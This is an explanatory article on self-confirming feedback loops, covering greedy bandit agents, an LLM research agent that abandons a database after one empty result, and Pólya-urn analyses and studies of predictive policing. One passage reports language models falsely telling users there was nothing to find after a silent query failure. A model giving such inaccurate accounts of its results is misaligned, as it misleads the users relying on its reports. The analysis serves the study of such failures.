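# How agents that choose their own observations can keep confirming a mistake

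## What is a self-confirming loop, and when can one arise?

A self-confirming loop is a cycle in which a system's belief leads it to choose observations that miss the evidence against that belief. It can arise in any system that chooses what to observe next based on what it has already observed, such as a bank deciding whom to lend to or a language model doing research with search tools. The system may reason carefully about all the data it has and still be wrong, because its earlier choices determined which data it collected.

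In a hypothetical case, a company sets up a language model to answer staff questions about past equipment failures. The model can query an internal maintenance database or search the web. On its first question it queries the database, gets an empty result, and writes a note that the database is useless and it should use web search. It reads its notes before each new question, so it never queries the database again. The database could answer 80% of the questions that staff ask, compared with 50% for web search, but the first question happened to be one of the 20% it couldn't answer. Six months later the note is still in place, and no result has contradicted it.

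### The cycle, step by step

The model in this example is an *agent*, a system that repeatedly chooses an action, observes the result and updates its beliefs. A "belief" here is just an estimate or note that the system stores and acts on. For each question, the agent uses its beliefs about the two sources to choose one, then updates its beliefs based on what that source returns. After the first question, it always chooses web search, so it updates only its estimate for web search, and its estimate for the database stays as it was after one unlucky query.

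An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has seen so far. This agent follows a *greedy rule*, which always takes the action with the best current estimate. Taking that action is called *exploitation*. A second query to the database would have been *exploration*, which means choosing an action in order to learn from it. By the agent's own estimate that query would be a waste, so exploration is easy to leave out. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, add that exploration burdens the current user for the benefit of later ones and makes systems harder to build.

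Mathematicians study the choice between the two sources as a *bandit problem*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the result of the option it picked. Suppose the agent begins by trying each source once. The database fails with probability 0.2 and web search succeeds with probability 0.5, so with probability 0.1 the agent starts with an average of 0 for the database and 1 for web search. The average for web search can later fall, but never to 0, because it includes a success, so the greedy rule never returns to the database. At least one run in ten gets stuck on web search for good and loses, on average, 30 answers per hundred questions.

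Slivkins and colleagues work out in general when this can happen. The greedy rule can get permanently stuck if there is a false picture of the options, which they call a decoy, in which a worse option looks best and that option's average is correct. Let *f*\* give the true average of each option and *a*\* be the best option. A decoy *f*′ with favourite option *a*′ satisfies *f*′(*a*′) = *f*\*(*a*′) < *f*\*(*a*\*). Here the decoy is "the database answers nothing, web search answers half". Further web searches keep confirming it because it is right about web search. They prove that the chance of getting stuck on a decoy is above zero, but caution that it may be very small.

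The *sampling probability* of an option is the chance that the policy observes it at a given step. The database's sampling probability dropped to zero after the first question. If it had stayed at 5%, the agent would have queried the database about once in twenty questions and probably corrected its note within weeks. Statisticians say that a policy has *coverage* when every option that matters keeps a sampling probability above zero. They call data *adaptively collected* when earlier results influenced what was sampled at each step, as in the agent's notes.

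Such empty results are common in practice. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) queried a commercial people-search service for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. The service returned 28,417 records when the rank was spelled "vp", but no records and no error message when it was spelled "vice_president". When they ran twelve language models on tasks with silent failures like this one, the models noticed the problem in 12% of cases and repaired it in none. In 41% they wrongly told the user that there was nothing to find. These were single tasks, so the study shows the false belief forming but not what an agent would later do with it. In the people-search example, exploring would have had to mean trying another spelling, because repeating the same query would have returned nothing again.

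### Three conditions

A self-confirming loop can arise only when an agent's belief guides what it observes, the agent learns nothing about what it does not observe, and no outside source supplies the missing information.

Suppose first that the agent's belief no longer affects which source it uses. The company makes the agent choose by coin toss, so half the queries go to the database, and the estimate climbs towards 80%. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) make the same observation about software that decides where to send a police patrol. If the officer goes to a randomly chosen district each day, the estimates converge on the true crime rates. But a rule that ignores belief must also send some queries to the database. If a developer had hard-wired the agent to use only web search, the false note would survive, because the agent would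 still collect no data on the database. That would be an ordinary blind spot rather than a loop, since no belief produced it.

An agent can keep its greedy rule and still discover its mistake if it also sees what the option it rejected would have returned. If each web search comes with an extra line showing the database's result, a few questions are enough to show that the note is wrong. Economists have formal versions of this result in the theory of self-confirming equilibrium, a resting point at which each player's belief fits everything that player observes. Berk–Nash equilibrium is a related concept for agents whose possible explanations may all be wrong. According to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), only the correct belief fits the data when feedback is fully informative. *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games* (2018) gives a weaker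 requirement. If players see their own payoffs, and what they learn about the world does not depend on their own action, then any action that a confirmed belief supports is also the best response to the actual world.

Indirect knowledge can also correct the mistake. If the agent knew that the two success rates add up to 130%, it could work out from web searches alone that the database succeeds 80% of the time. Slivkins and colleagues give two options whose success rates have a known total as a case where the greedy rule succeeds.

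The last way out of the loop is information from elsewhere. In one trace from *Lessons from Luck* (2026), a study of how lessons written after one run affect an agent's next decision, a shipping tool had failed on the previous run. The agent also had a log covering months of runs, in which that tool had succeeded 210 times out of 240 and its rival 145 times out of 240. It kept the better tool and put the failure down to an occasional miss. But outside information has to be strong enough to overturn the belief. In the patrol model of Ensign and colleagues, crime reports from residents weaken the loop without removing it, because the incidents that officers discover themselves still accumulate wherever the software sends them. The third condition is therefore a matter of degree, since a little outside evidence, added to a record that the agent's own choices have already skewed, corrects only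 part of the error.

The agent would behave in exactly the same way if the database really were useless, and in that case it would be saving time. The agent cannot use its own record to tell which situation it is in.

### Three things people confuse it with

A *self-fulfilling prediction* causes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video platform that predicts a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently, and so makes the visitor more likely to watch it. (Predictions can also defeat themselves, as when a traffic service reports a quiet road and drivers fill it.) *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients who a model predicts will live longest.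 The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which respond best to radiotherapy. Those patients now go untreated and die sooner, and the model separates long survivors from short ones at least as well as before.

A random check distinguishes the two cases. An auditor who drew patients at random under the hospital's new policy would find that the predictions hold, while an auditor who sent random queries to the maintenance database would find that the agent's note is false. One case can turn into the other. If a manager reads the note and stops paying anyone to update the database, the records go stale and the note eventually becomes true.

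The term "self-confirming" is used in different ways. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post about AI systems that only answer questions, uses "self-confirming predictions" as another name for self-fulfilling prophecies. The database case fits the economists' usage instead, in which the observer sees only part of the world and the world itself need not change.

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, define *model collapse* as the decline of generative models as more and more AI-generated data goes into training their successors. Common patterns take over and rare ones fade. Researchers disagree about how urgent this is. Xie and Hu report that the decline can show within a few generations if too little fresh real data comes in, while *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers use the term, calculates from a simple model that total collapse poses virtually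 no present threat. Fresh real data protects against model collapse, but the agent in the database case has had only real data all along, and another thousand genuine web results would not correct its mistake.

When judging agents, it matters most not to confuse a self-confirming loop with misreading evidence already in hand. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models people who misinterpret new information as support for what they already think. They can become nearly certain of a falsehood even with an infinite supply of information. People use "confirmation bias" for both this misreading and selective looking. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson's definition also covers both, since it refers to selectivity in acquiring and using evidence.

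A self-confirming loop can arise even when an agent reads its observations correctly. Denrell (2024) shows this in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* with a learner that only averages its results. The learner samples an option twice; its true average payoff is zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If the first two results average above zero, the learner samples ten more times, and otherwise just once more. The expected average of all the results is −0.141, and the average is negative in 58.7% of runs. This happens because ten new results dilute a lucky start more than one new result dilutes an unlucky start. Denrell calls this the hot stove effect, in which learners correct their overestimates and keep their underestimates. Sampling an option less often is enough to produce a bias, even if the agent doesn't abandon the option completely. Here, unlike in the database case, the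 bias disappears as samples accumulate.

Real agents fail in both ways. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) had seven language models experiment on simulated gene networks, each with one hidden fault to identify. Where experiments could separate the true fault from a rival explanation, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, yet only 30% of those sessions ended in the right diagnosis. One agent misused its evidence by testing its favoured gene in three directions, getting three results that pointed elsewhere, and still naming that gene 14 experiments later. In 108 of the 420 sessions, the agent never touched the faulty component, and none of those sessions produced a correct diagnosis. We can't tell from the counts alone whether a belief kept the agents away.

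### Its place among feedback loops

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) groups the feedback loops in automated decision-making by what the decision changes. Each type can occur in lending.

| Loop | What the decision alters | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes up for a decision | People from groups with many refusals stop applying |
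| Individual | A person's real characteristics | A loan changes the borrower's actual creditworthiness |
| Feature | The measured characteristics | Repaying a loan raises the credit score |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A higher interest rate makes default likelier |
| ML model | The data from which the model learns | The bank sees repayment only from people it lent to |

The self-confirming loop is the last of these, the machine-learning (ML) model loop. In this loop, a case enters the training data only if the decision about it was positive. Pagan and colleagues count no loop if cases enter regardless of the decision. Their other examples are hiring software that learns only about the people a firm hired and policing software that records crime only where patrols go. The database case fits closely but not perfectly, because nobody retrains that agent and its notes take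 the place of training data.

Self-fulfilling predictions belong with the individual and outcome loops. The sampling loop is a borderline case. If a speech recogniser works badly for non-native speakers, they stop using it, and the developer stops getting data about them without having chosen to stop collecting it. Several loops can also run at once, as when a bank refuses some applicants, and so never learns whether they would have repaid, while charging others more, which makes them more likely to default.

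In lending, people decided in advance what the system would record, so an outsider can at least work out what is missing. An agent on a long task makes that choice again at every step, and a mistaken note from the first few minutes can shape hundreds of later searches. Gogleva and colleagues point out that language models now generate hypotheses, propose experiments, interpret the results and decide what to test next, and *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes growing use of such systems to do research on their own. If no person runs separate searches alongside the agent, the third condition holds by default, because an overseer can see only the record that the agent's own choices produced.

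## Why does a patrol algorithm keep returning to the same district?

A patrol algorithm keeps returning to the same district because officers add to a district's crime records when they patrol there, and the algorithm treats more records as a sign of more crime. One visit can then lead to more visits, even if the district next door has just as much crime. Ensign and colleagues built a model of this process that is simple enough to solve exactly.

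*Predictive policing* software estimates where crime is likely so that police can send patrols there. It learns from *discovered incidents*, which are recorded because an officer was present, such as a drug deal seen on patrol, and *reported incidents*, which residents tell the police about, such as most burglaries. Only discovered incidents depend on where the software sent the officer, so the model starts with those alone.

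### The urn

A city has two districts, A and B, and one officer who visits one of them each day. An urn holds a ball for every crime on record, red for district A and black for district B. Each morning the dispatcher draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. The dispatcher adds another ball of the same colour only if the officer finds a crime there. The dispatcher never adds a ball for the district the officer did not visit.

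Let *n*_A and *n*_B be the numbers of red and black balls. The sampling probability of district A, the chance that the officer goes there, is its share of the balls, *x* = *n*_A/(*n*_A + *n*_B). Let λ_A be the chance that a visit to A turns up a crime, and λ_B the same chance for B. Ensign and colleagues' standard is that each district's share of the patrols should equal its share of the crime, so the correct share for A is λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B).

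### Two districts with the same crime rate

If both districts have the same crime rate, the officer should spend half the days in each, but the urn does not tend towards that split. Days without a discovery change nothing, and on a day with a discovery the new ball is red with probability *x*. The shared crime rate affects how fast balls accumulate but not their colours.

The remaining process is a Pólya urn, a famous model in probability theory. Eggenberger and Pólya introduced it in 1923 as a simple model of contagious disease, according to *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (Renlund, 2010). Its long-run behaviour follows from simple arithmetic. If the urn starts with three red balls and two black ones, the chance that the next three records are red, red, black is 3/5 × 4/6 × 2/7 = 4/35. The chance that they are black, red, red is 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7, which is also 4/35.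 The order never affects the probability, because reordering the records only rearranges the numerators.

A coin with an unknown bias has the same property. The urn behaves exactly as if someone had picked a bias *p* at random at the start and then tossed that coin to decide the colour of every new record. The bias follows a Beta(*n*_A, *n*_B) distribution, whose density at *p* is proportional to *p*^(*n*_A − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*n*_B − 1), where *n*_A and *n*_B are the starting values. Once *p* is fixed, the share of red balls converges to *p* by the law of large numbers, as *Basic models and questions in statistical network analysis* (2016) sets out.

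Each district's long-run share of patrols is random, and only the starting records affect the odds. If two districts start with one record each, every split between 0% and 100% is equally likely. If they start with 609 and 379 records, the counts for two Oakland districts that Ensign and colleagues use in their simulations, the first district's share has a mean of 61.6% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. So a new system can settle at almost any split, depending on its first few discoveries, while a system with a long history stays close to its starting split.

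In *Bias in algorithms* (2022), the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) simulated two neighbourhoods with equal crime. The simulation began with 20% of the police in one and 80% in the other, then sent patrols in proportion to the crimes observed. The split stayed at 20/80 throughout. The loop was self-confirming because each week's records matched the allocation that produced them. FRA does not call it a runaway loop, since the split did not get worse.

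### Two districts with different crime rates

Now suppose a visit turns up a crime 11% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B, so A's correct share of the records is 11/21, or 52.4%. If the records start out even, the officer divides the days evenly and A supplies 52.4% of the new records. But once A holds 52.4% of the records, it also gets 52.4% of the visits, and with more visits and a higher rate per visit, it supplies 54.8% of the next records. A's higher crime rate is then counted twice, once in what the officer finds on each visit and again in how often the officer visits.

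In general, with *n* balls in the urn, one day changes A's share on average by about

(λ_A − λ_B) × *x*(1 − *x*) / *n*

If λ_A is larger than λ_B, this is positive for every *x* between 0 and 1, so the share keeps drifting upwards. Renlund proves that the share in this kind of urn must converge to a point where the average change is zero and small disturbances die out, and here the only such point is *x* = 1. In the long run all the patrols go to A, whether the rates are 11% and 10% or 90% and 1%, and whichever district started with more records.

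*A note on Pólya urns* (Janson, 2025) gives a more intuitive proof. Each ball has its own clock, which rings at random times, and the ball multiplies when its clock rings. The two colours then grow like separate populations. In the patrol example, the red balls grow like *e*^(0.11*t*) and the black ones like *e*^(0.10*t*), so the black share must eventually shrink towards zero, although a lucky start can keep black ahead for a long time.

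At these growth rates, the process is slow, because the ratio of black balls to red falls only as the number of red balls to the power −1/11. If each district starts with 100 records, A's count must grow 2,048-fold before it has twice as many as B. At one visit a day, that takes nearly 8,000 years on the average path. When the rates are this close, no police force will reach the limit where one district gets all patrols, and the starting records matter far more.

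Patrols shift faster when the gap between the districts' incident rates is wider. For the two Oakland districts, Ensign and colleagues use rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the busier one should get 56.7% of patrols. When the model starts from 609 and 379 records and adds a ball for each incident discovered, the busier district's share of patrols rises on average from 62% to about 66% in a year, which is a modest move further from the correct share.

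Whether sending every patrol to A is a mistake depends on what the patrols are for. A force that wanted its one officer to find as many crimes as possible would send that officer to A every day, and the urn model eventually does the same. But the resulting record is clearly wrong. It eventually shows nearly all crime in A, although 10/21 of it happens in B, so it will mislead anyone who uses it to compare the two districts.

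### Reports from residents

The urn also shows how far reports from residents weaken the loop.

Write *a* = 3.69 and *b* = 2.82 for the Oakland rates. Assume that residents report incidents at these rates, that an officer on the spot discovers further incidents at the same rates, and that each incident of either kind adds one ball. On an average day, reports add *a* red balls and *b* black balls wherever the officer is. Discoveries add *a* red balls if the officer is in A, which has probability *x*, and *b* black balls otherwise. A's share stops moving when the new balls arrive in the same proportion as the balls already in the urn:

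*x* = (*a* + *ax*) / (*a* + *ax* + *b* + *b*(1 − *x*))

Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

(*a* − *b*)*x*² + 2*bx* − *a* = 0

With the Oakland figures, the equation is 0.87*x*² + 5.64*x* − 3.69 = 0. Its only root between 0 and 1 is 0.599, so A ends up with about 60% of the patrols, although its correct share is 56.7%. Renlund's theorem also applies here, because it allows a single draw to add balls of both colours.

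Changing the weights changes the size of the error but cannot eliminate it as long as discovered incidents have any weight. Reports move A's share, *x*, towards the correct value, *a*/(*a* + *b*). Discoveries raise it by an amount proportional to (*a* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*), which is still positive when the share is correct, so the two effects can balance only when the share is too high.

| Weight on discovered incidents | A's long-run share of patrols |
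|---|---|
| 0% | 57% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 66% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 99% | 97% |
| 100% | 100% |

For these two districts, the error is small until incidents discovered by patrols dominate the record. The type of crime therefore matters. Drug offences rarely have a victim who calls the police, so most recorded ones are discovered by patrols, while most recorded burglaries are reported by residents. FRA found a similar threshold in its simulation. When crime rates differed between the districts, patrols got stuck in a runaway feedback loop if residents reported about a tenth of crimes or none.

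The calculation also assumes that residents of both districts report crime equally readily. FRA notes that reporting varies with the type of crime and the victim's socio-economic status. If people in A were twice as likely to call the police as people in B, the reports alone would lead the algorithm to send too large a share of patrols to A.

### Dropping some of the records

Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the algorithm's input without changing the algorithm. When the officer discovers an incident, the dispatcher drops it from the data with a probability equal to the chance that the officer was sent to that district. If A had an 80% chance of the visit and B had a 20% chance, the dispatcher keeps 20% of the incidents found in A and 80% of those found in B.

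To see why this works, let *p*_A and *p*_B be the two sampling probabilities, which add up to 1. A red ball goes in only if the officer visits A, finds a crime there and the dispatcher keeps the record:

*p*_A × λ_A × (1 − *p*_A) = *p*_A *p*_B λ_A

For a black ball the chance is

*p*_B × λ_B × (1 − *p*_B) = *p*_A *p*_B λ_B

Both expressions contain the factor *p*_A *p*_B, which cancels when one is divided by the other. New records therefore arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B no matter how the patrols are split, and the urn converges to the correct share. In the example with an 80% chance of visiting A and rates of 11% and 10%, the chances of adding a new ball are 1.76% for red and 1.6% for black, a ratio of 11 to 10. Reported incidents do not need this thinning because they do not depend on where the officer went.

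The correction requires the dispatcher to know the sampling probabilities, throws away a lot of data, and can be slow. With 609 records in A and 7 in B, the dispatcher at first keeps only one in 88 of the incidents found in A, and the officer hardly ever visits B. If the true rates were 3.69 in A and 2.82 in B, the officer would still be spending about 95% of days in A after a year on the average path. This is because the dispatcher filters only new records, so the old ones keep skewing the patrols until new ones outnumber them.

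The cancellation also works only with two districts. If three districts have crime rates in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, the same rule drives the quietest district's share of patrols to zero and splits the rest 60/40 between the other two. Keeping each incident with a probability inversely proportional to its district's sampling probability works for any number of districts. Statisticians more often do the equivalent by giving rarely sampled observations a larger weight.

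### From the urn to PredPol

PredPol, a commercial program, does not use an urn. Its formula comes from earthquake research, where seismologists use it to predict aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide a city into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and give box *n* at time *t* the predicted crime rate

λ_*n*(*t*) = μ_*n* + Σ θω *e*^(−ω(*t* − *t*_*i*))

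The sum runs over the past crimes in the box, which happened at times *t*_*i*. The first term, μ_*n*, is a constant background rate, which the program sets high where the past year has many recorded crimes. The second term reflects the observation that one burglary is often soon followed by another nearby. Each recorded crime immediately raises the predicted rate by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω, adding θ expected crimes in total. The program estimates μ_*n*, θ and ω by calculating how likely each recorded crime is to be an "aftershock" of an earlier one, and repeats this every morning on the latest 365 days of data.

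Seismologists can use such a formula safely because their instruments cover the ground whether or not they expect an earthquake. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites an observation that in earthquake research "you have seismographs everywhere". A patrol is more like a seismograph moved each day to wherever it last registered a tremor. In PredPol's formula, each incident an officer discovers raises both terms for the box where it was found, which makes another patrol there more likely.

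Ensign and colleagues simulated both systems with Oakland drug-crime data, running the urn 1,000 times and PredPol's model 300 times for a year each. The districts started with 609, 379 and 7 recorded incidents. An urn initially sends 62% of patrols to the first district when it is paired with the second, and 99% when it is paired with the third. Without the correction, both systems developed runaway feedback. Filtering the input stopped it and let the systems learn the true crime rates. The PredPol simulations matter because the proofs cover only the urn, and PredPol uses a different formula with fading aftershocks. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) shows a similar drift in simulated Baltimore, where patrols start fairly evenly spread and are more concentrated about a year later.

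These simulations show what PredPol's formula does when given drug incidents that police discovered, and sources differ on how closely that matches the program's actual use. The *Primer* describes PredPol's data as including discovered incidents. But in the Los Angeles trial that Mohler and colleagues ran, the program predicted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report themselves. In one Los Angeles division, 62% of the program's boxes on a given day were on the map again thirty days later, but a real and lasting hotspot would produce the same repetition.

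### Counts without visits

In all these versions, the algorithm goes wrong because it adds up discovered crimes without dividing by the number of visits. Say the officer has visited A 1,000 times and found 110 crimes, and has visited B 200 times and found 20. By count, A has 85% of the crime and should get 85% of the patrols. Per visit, the rates are 11% in A and 10% in B. The agent in the maintenance-database example had queried the database only once and had too little data to discover its mistake. Here the officer has plenty of data on both districts, and in the urn model neither district's sampling probability ever reaches zero, but the algorithm doesn't use the number of visits.

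PredPol's formula estimates the background rate by dividing the number of background crimes by the length of the data window. That is the right denominator for burglaries, which residents can report on any day of the year, but crimes that only a patrol can discover should be divided by the time patrols spent in the box.

The exact results rely on several simplifying assumptions, including a single officer who sees one district a day. A larger force could watch both districts at once, but if it divided its patrols in proportion to the records, the average drift would be the same and only the random variation would shrink. FRA's unchanging 20/80 split is the equal-rates result with almost all the randomness removed.

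The assumption that patrols are proportional to records matters more. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews urns in which the chance of adding a colour can depend in any way on its current share. If that chance is plotted against the share, the share can settle only where the curve meets the diagonal. With equal crime rates and proportional patrols, the curve lies on the diagonal, so any split can persist. If patrols respond more sharply than that, a small lead grows even between two identical districts. When FRA replaced the proportional rule with naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning method, one of its two equal neighbourhoods had all the police after 40 weeks. Actual deployments can respond more sharply still. In the Los Angeles trial, officers received a map of only the 20 highest-ranked boxes. A weaker response shrinks a lead. If the dispatcher sent patrols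 in proportion to the square root of each district's records, the urn would settle at the correct share without any filtering.

The model also leaves out deterrence, the main reason to patrol. Mohler and colleagues found that patrols guided by the program reduced crime by 7.4% on average. This effect would not stop the loop if each visit cut the officer's discoveries by the same percentage in both districts, because the ratio between the discovery rates would not change. It would slow the loop if it built up with repeated patrols, so that officers found less and less per visit in the district they patrolled more.

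Finally, the officer in the model discovers crime at its true rate. Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* notes that patrols may deter some offences while uncovering minor ones that used to go undetected. FRA adds that street drug dealing is much easier to see than fraud or tax evasion. If two districts had equal crime but officers noticed twice as much of it in A, the record-dropping correction would settle on sending two thirds of the patrols to A, because it removes only the distortion caused by where officers go.

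## Has the patrol loop been observed in real cities?

The studies that show the complete patrol loop are simulations, some of which use real crime records. Field studies have measured parts of it, and the most detailed one suggests that patrols can lower the number of crimes recorded in an area as well as raise it. To observe the whole loop in a real city, researchers would have to track how patrols change the records and compare the records with a measure of crime that does not come from the police.

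### Simulations with real crime records

Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, built such a measure for drug crime in Oakland. They combined a synthetic population (artificial residents matching the city's demographics) with a national health survey on drug use to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a grid. Estimated drug use rates were fairly even across the city, but police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes, as in areas outside them.

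Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published formula on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar across the groups. The simulated patrols added nothing to the records, so this result shows the formula reproducing a disparity already in them, not a loop.

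The researchers added the loop in a second experiment. Whenever the formula flagged a square, they raised the number of crimes observed there by 20% and fed the extra crimes back into the formula. The predicted gap between flagged squares and the rest grew wider than in the run without extra crimes. The 20% is an assumption, so the experiment shows only what would happen if patrols found that much more crime. The increase is also small compared with the distortion at the start, because a square flagged every day would end up with 1.2 times its actual records, while the records already differed 200-fold.

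Critics objected that people do not always take drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that about 65% of the incidents involved possession rather than dealing, and that most drug use happens indoors. That includes use at parties and nightclubs, so the estimates are rough, but such errors seem unlikely to produce a 200-fold gap.

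*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* modelled discovery in more detail, using Baltimore's crime records. The simulation placed 40 or 400 officers in neighbourhoods on each of 300 days. Each officer had a 50% chance of noticing any crime in the same neighbourhood, so with two officers there, the chance that at least one noticed it was 75%. The next day's placement used the crimes they noticed and, in half the scenarios, a random 40% of crimes to represent residents' reports.

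The study compared PredPol's formula with two hot-spot maps, which show the smoothed density of past crimes. One map used the last month of records and the other used a year or more. The table shows in how many of the eight scenarios each system became less equal over time.

| What got worse over 300 days | PredPol's formula | One-month map | Long-history map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
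| Gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in share of police | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

PredPol's formula nevertheless did best on average. It detected the largest share of crimes in seven scenarios and treated neighbourhoods most equally in six. But inequality between neighbourhoods grew fastest under PredPol's formula in most scenarios, and slowest under the long-history map in six. By the last day, the long-history map was detecting the most crime in six scenarios. A city that chose its system based on a one-year test could therefore choose one that does worse later.

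A long history probably slows the drift here for the same reason it does in the urn model. PredPol's formula started with the same year of data but gives recent crimes more weight, so new discoveries probably count for more.

The real pattern of crime shifted during the 300 days, so these trends don't show the effect of the loop alone. The simulation also treats Baltimore's crime records as complete and leaves out deterrence.

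### Is the bias in the model or the data?

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues attribute the bias to the model, because they got biased feedback loops even when they simulated predictive policing on completely random crime data. The Baltimore study objects that only the ten top-ranked regions received police, so some regions had to get patrols even if all were equal. It adds that no hot spots formed on the random data once Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback. The objection seems right insofar as the formula alone did not produce hot spots.

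In Baltimore, the results depended on both the model and the data. PredPol's predictions drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when its formula used only aggravated assault records, but towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it used all crimes. The racial gap sometimes narrowed for a while because the drift ran against the initial imbalance, and a longer run might have widened it again in the other direction. Even with the same data, inequality grew at different rates under different models.

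### The dispute over which crimes go in

PredPol responded to the Oakland study by saying that its software does not use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests. In Mic's article *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, a company representative said that drug crimes "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". The company thus conceded Lum and Isaac's point about drug records but denied that it applied to its product. The makers of HunchLab, a rival program, likewise said that they relied on victims' reports of property and violent crime.

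PredPol's predictions may not always have excluded drug and nuisance crimes. Isaac's 2018 dissertation, *Human in the Loop*, cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company predicted. It also quotes an account of police in Kent, England, adding nuisance crimes to the data when they tried PredPol in 2013.

If a department uses only victims' reports, and patrols do not affect whether victims report, the loop cannot form. Lum replies that reports are uneven too. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested how much this matters. They used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, where the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across 19 districts. They simulated six years of crime, removed unreported crimes according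 to each district's reporting rate, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the remaining data. Each day the model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime.

The model picked only 20% of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén, the district with the most victims per resident and the lowest reporting rate. It picked 126% of the true number in Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with low reporting, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be picked as a hot spot. A simple moving average gave similar results, so the problem came mainly from the data.

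Knowing the reporting rates helped only partly. When Akpinar and colleagues divided each prediction by its district's reporting rate, most districts got about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. The correction multiplies every square in a district by the same factor, so it doesn't adjust for some squares losing more reports than others by chance. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for differences in reporting by comparing areas with similar crime records, but cautions that these differences are not estimates of missing crime.

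The Bogotá simulation has no patrols, so its errors come from a fixed blind spot rather than a feedback loop. The developers' objection therefore holds against the claim of runaway feedback, but it does not show that the data are neutral. It also assumes that patrols don't change how often people report crime. Isaac cites a 1998 study of 26 American cities by the economist Steven Levitt, in which 10% more officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% higher reporting rate for household thefts. That effect is small, but it would create some feedback even without drug or arrest data.

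### The Los Angeles trial

The main experimental evidence comes from the Los Angeles trial that Mohler and colleagues ran between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler later examined the trial's arrest records in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). Brantingham and Mohler are co-founders of PredPol.

Each day, in each of three police divisions, a random draw decided whether officers received a map of 20 boxes from the algorithm or one from a human analyst. Officers did not know which kind of map they had. The analysis covers 124 days in Foothill, 152 in North Hollywood and 234 in Southwest.

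The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests per division were level or slightly lower on algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on those days, but the algorithm's boxes also contained more reported crime. Arrests per crime were about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions, and in Foothill they were lower on algorithm days (8.5% against 14.9%).

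Isaac disputes the finding on ethnicity. He converted the arrests inside the boxes to rates per 100,000 residents and found a significant rise for Black residents, including a 122% increase in Southwest. But a division has the same residents on both kinds of day, so dividing by population cannot change any group's percentage increase. Converting to rates can make a few arrests in a small group look like many, and Isaac appears to have run the significance tests on these rates instead of the actual counts. The 122% rise still deserves attention, because a non-significant test does not rule out that the algorithm affected who was arrested.

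The bigger problem for detecting the loop is that the trial randomised days. Suppose officers following the algorithm's map on Monday discover extra crimes in a box. Those crimes enter the records, which both the algorithm and the analyst can use on Tuesday. Any accumulated distortion then affects both kinds of day, so comparing them cancels it out. The trial can test whether the algorithm's map immediately changes who is arrested compared with the analyst's, but not whether months of use make the records less accurate. It also has no group of days without directed patrols.

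The three experiments were also short, lasting between 167 and 239 days, whereas even the urn with Oakland's rates drifts by only a few percentage points in a year. The Los Angeles software relied on crimes that victims usually report, so any loop should have been weaker still. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to those conditions and say that pessimism may be warranted if a department used arrests or crimes that depend on officers' discretion. Because a system can pass a fairness test at launch and become unfair later, *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulates many possible futures for a system before deployment.

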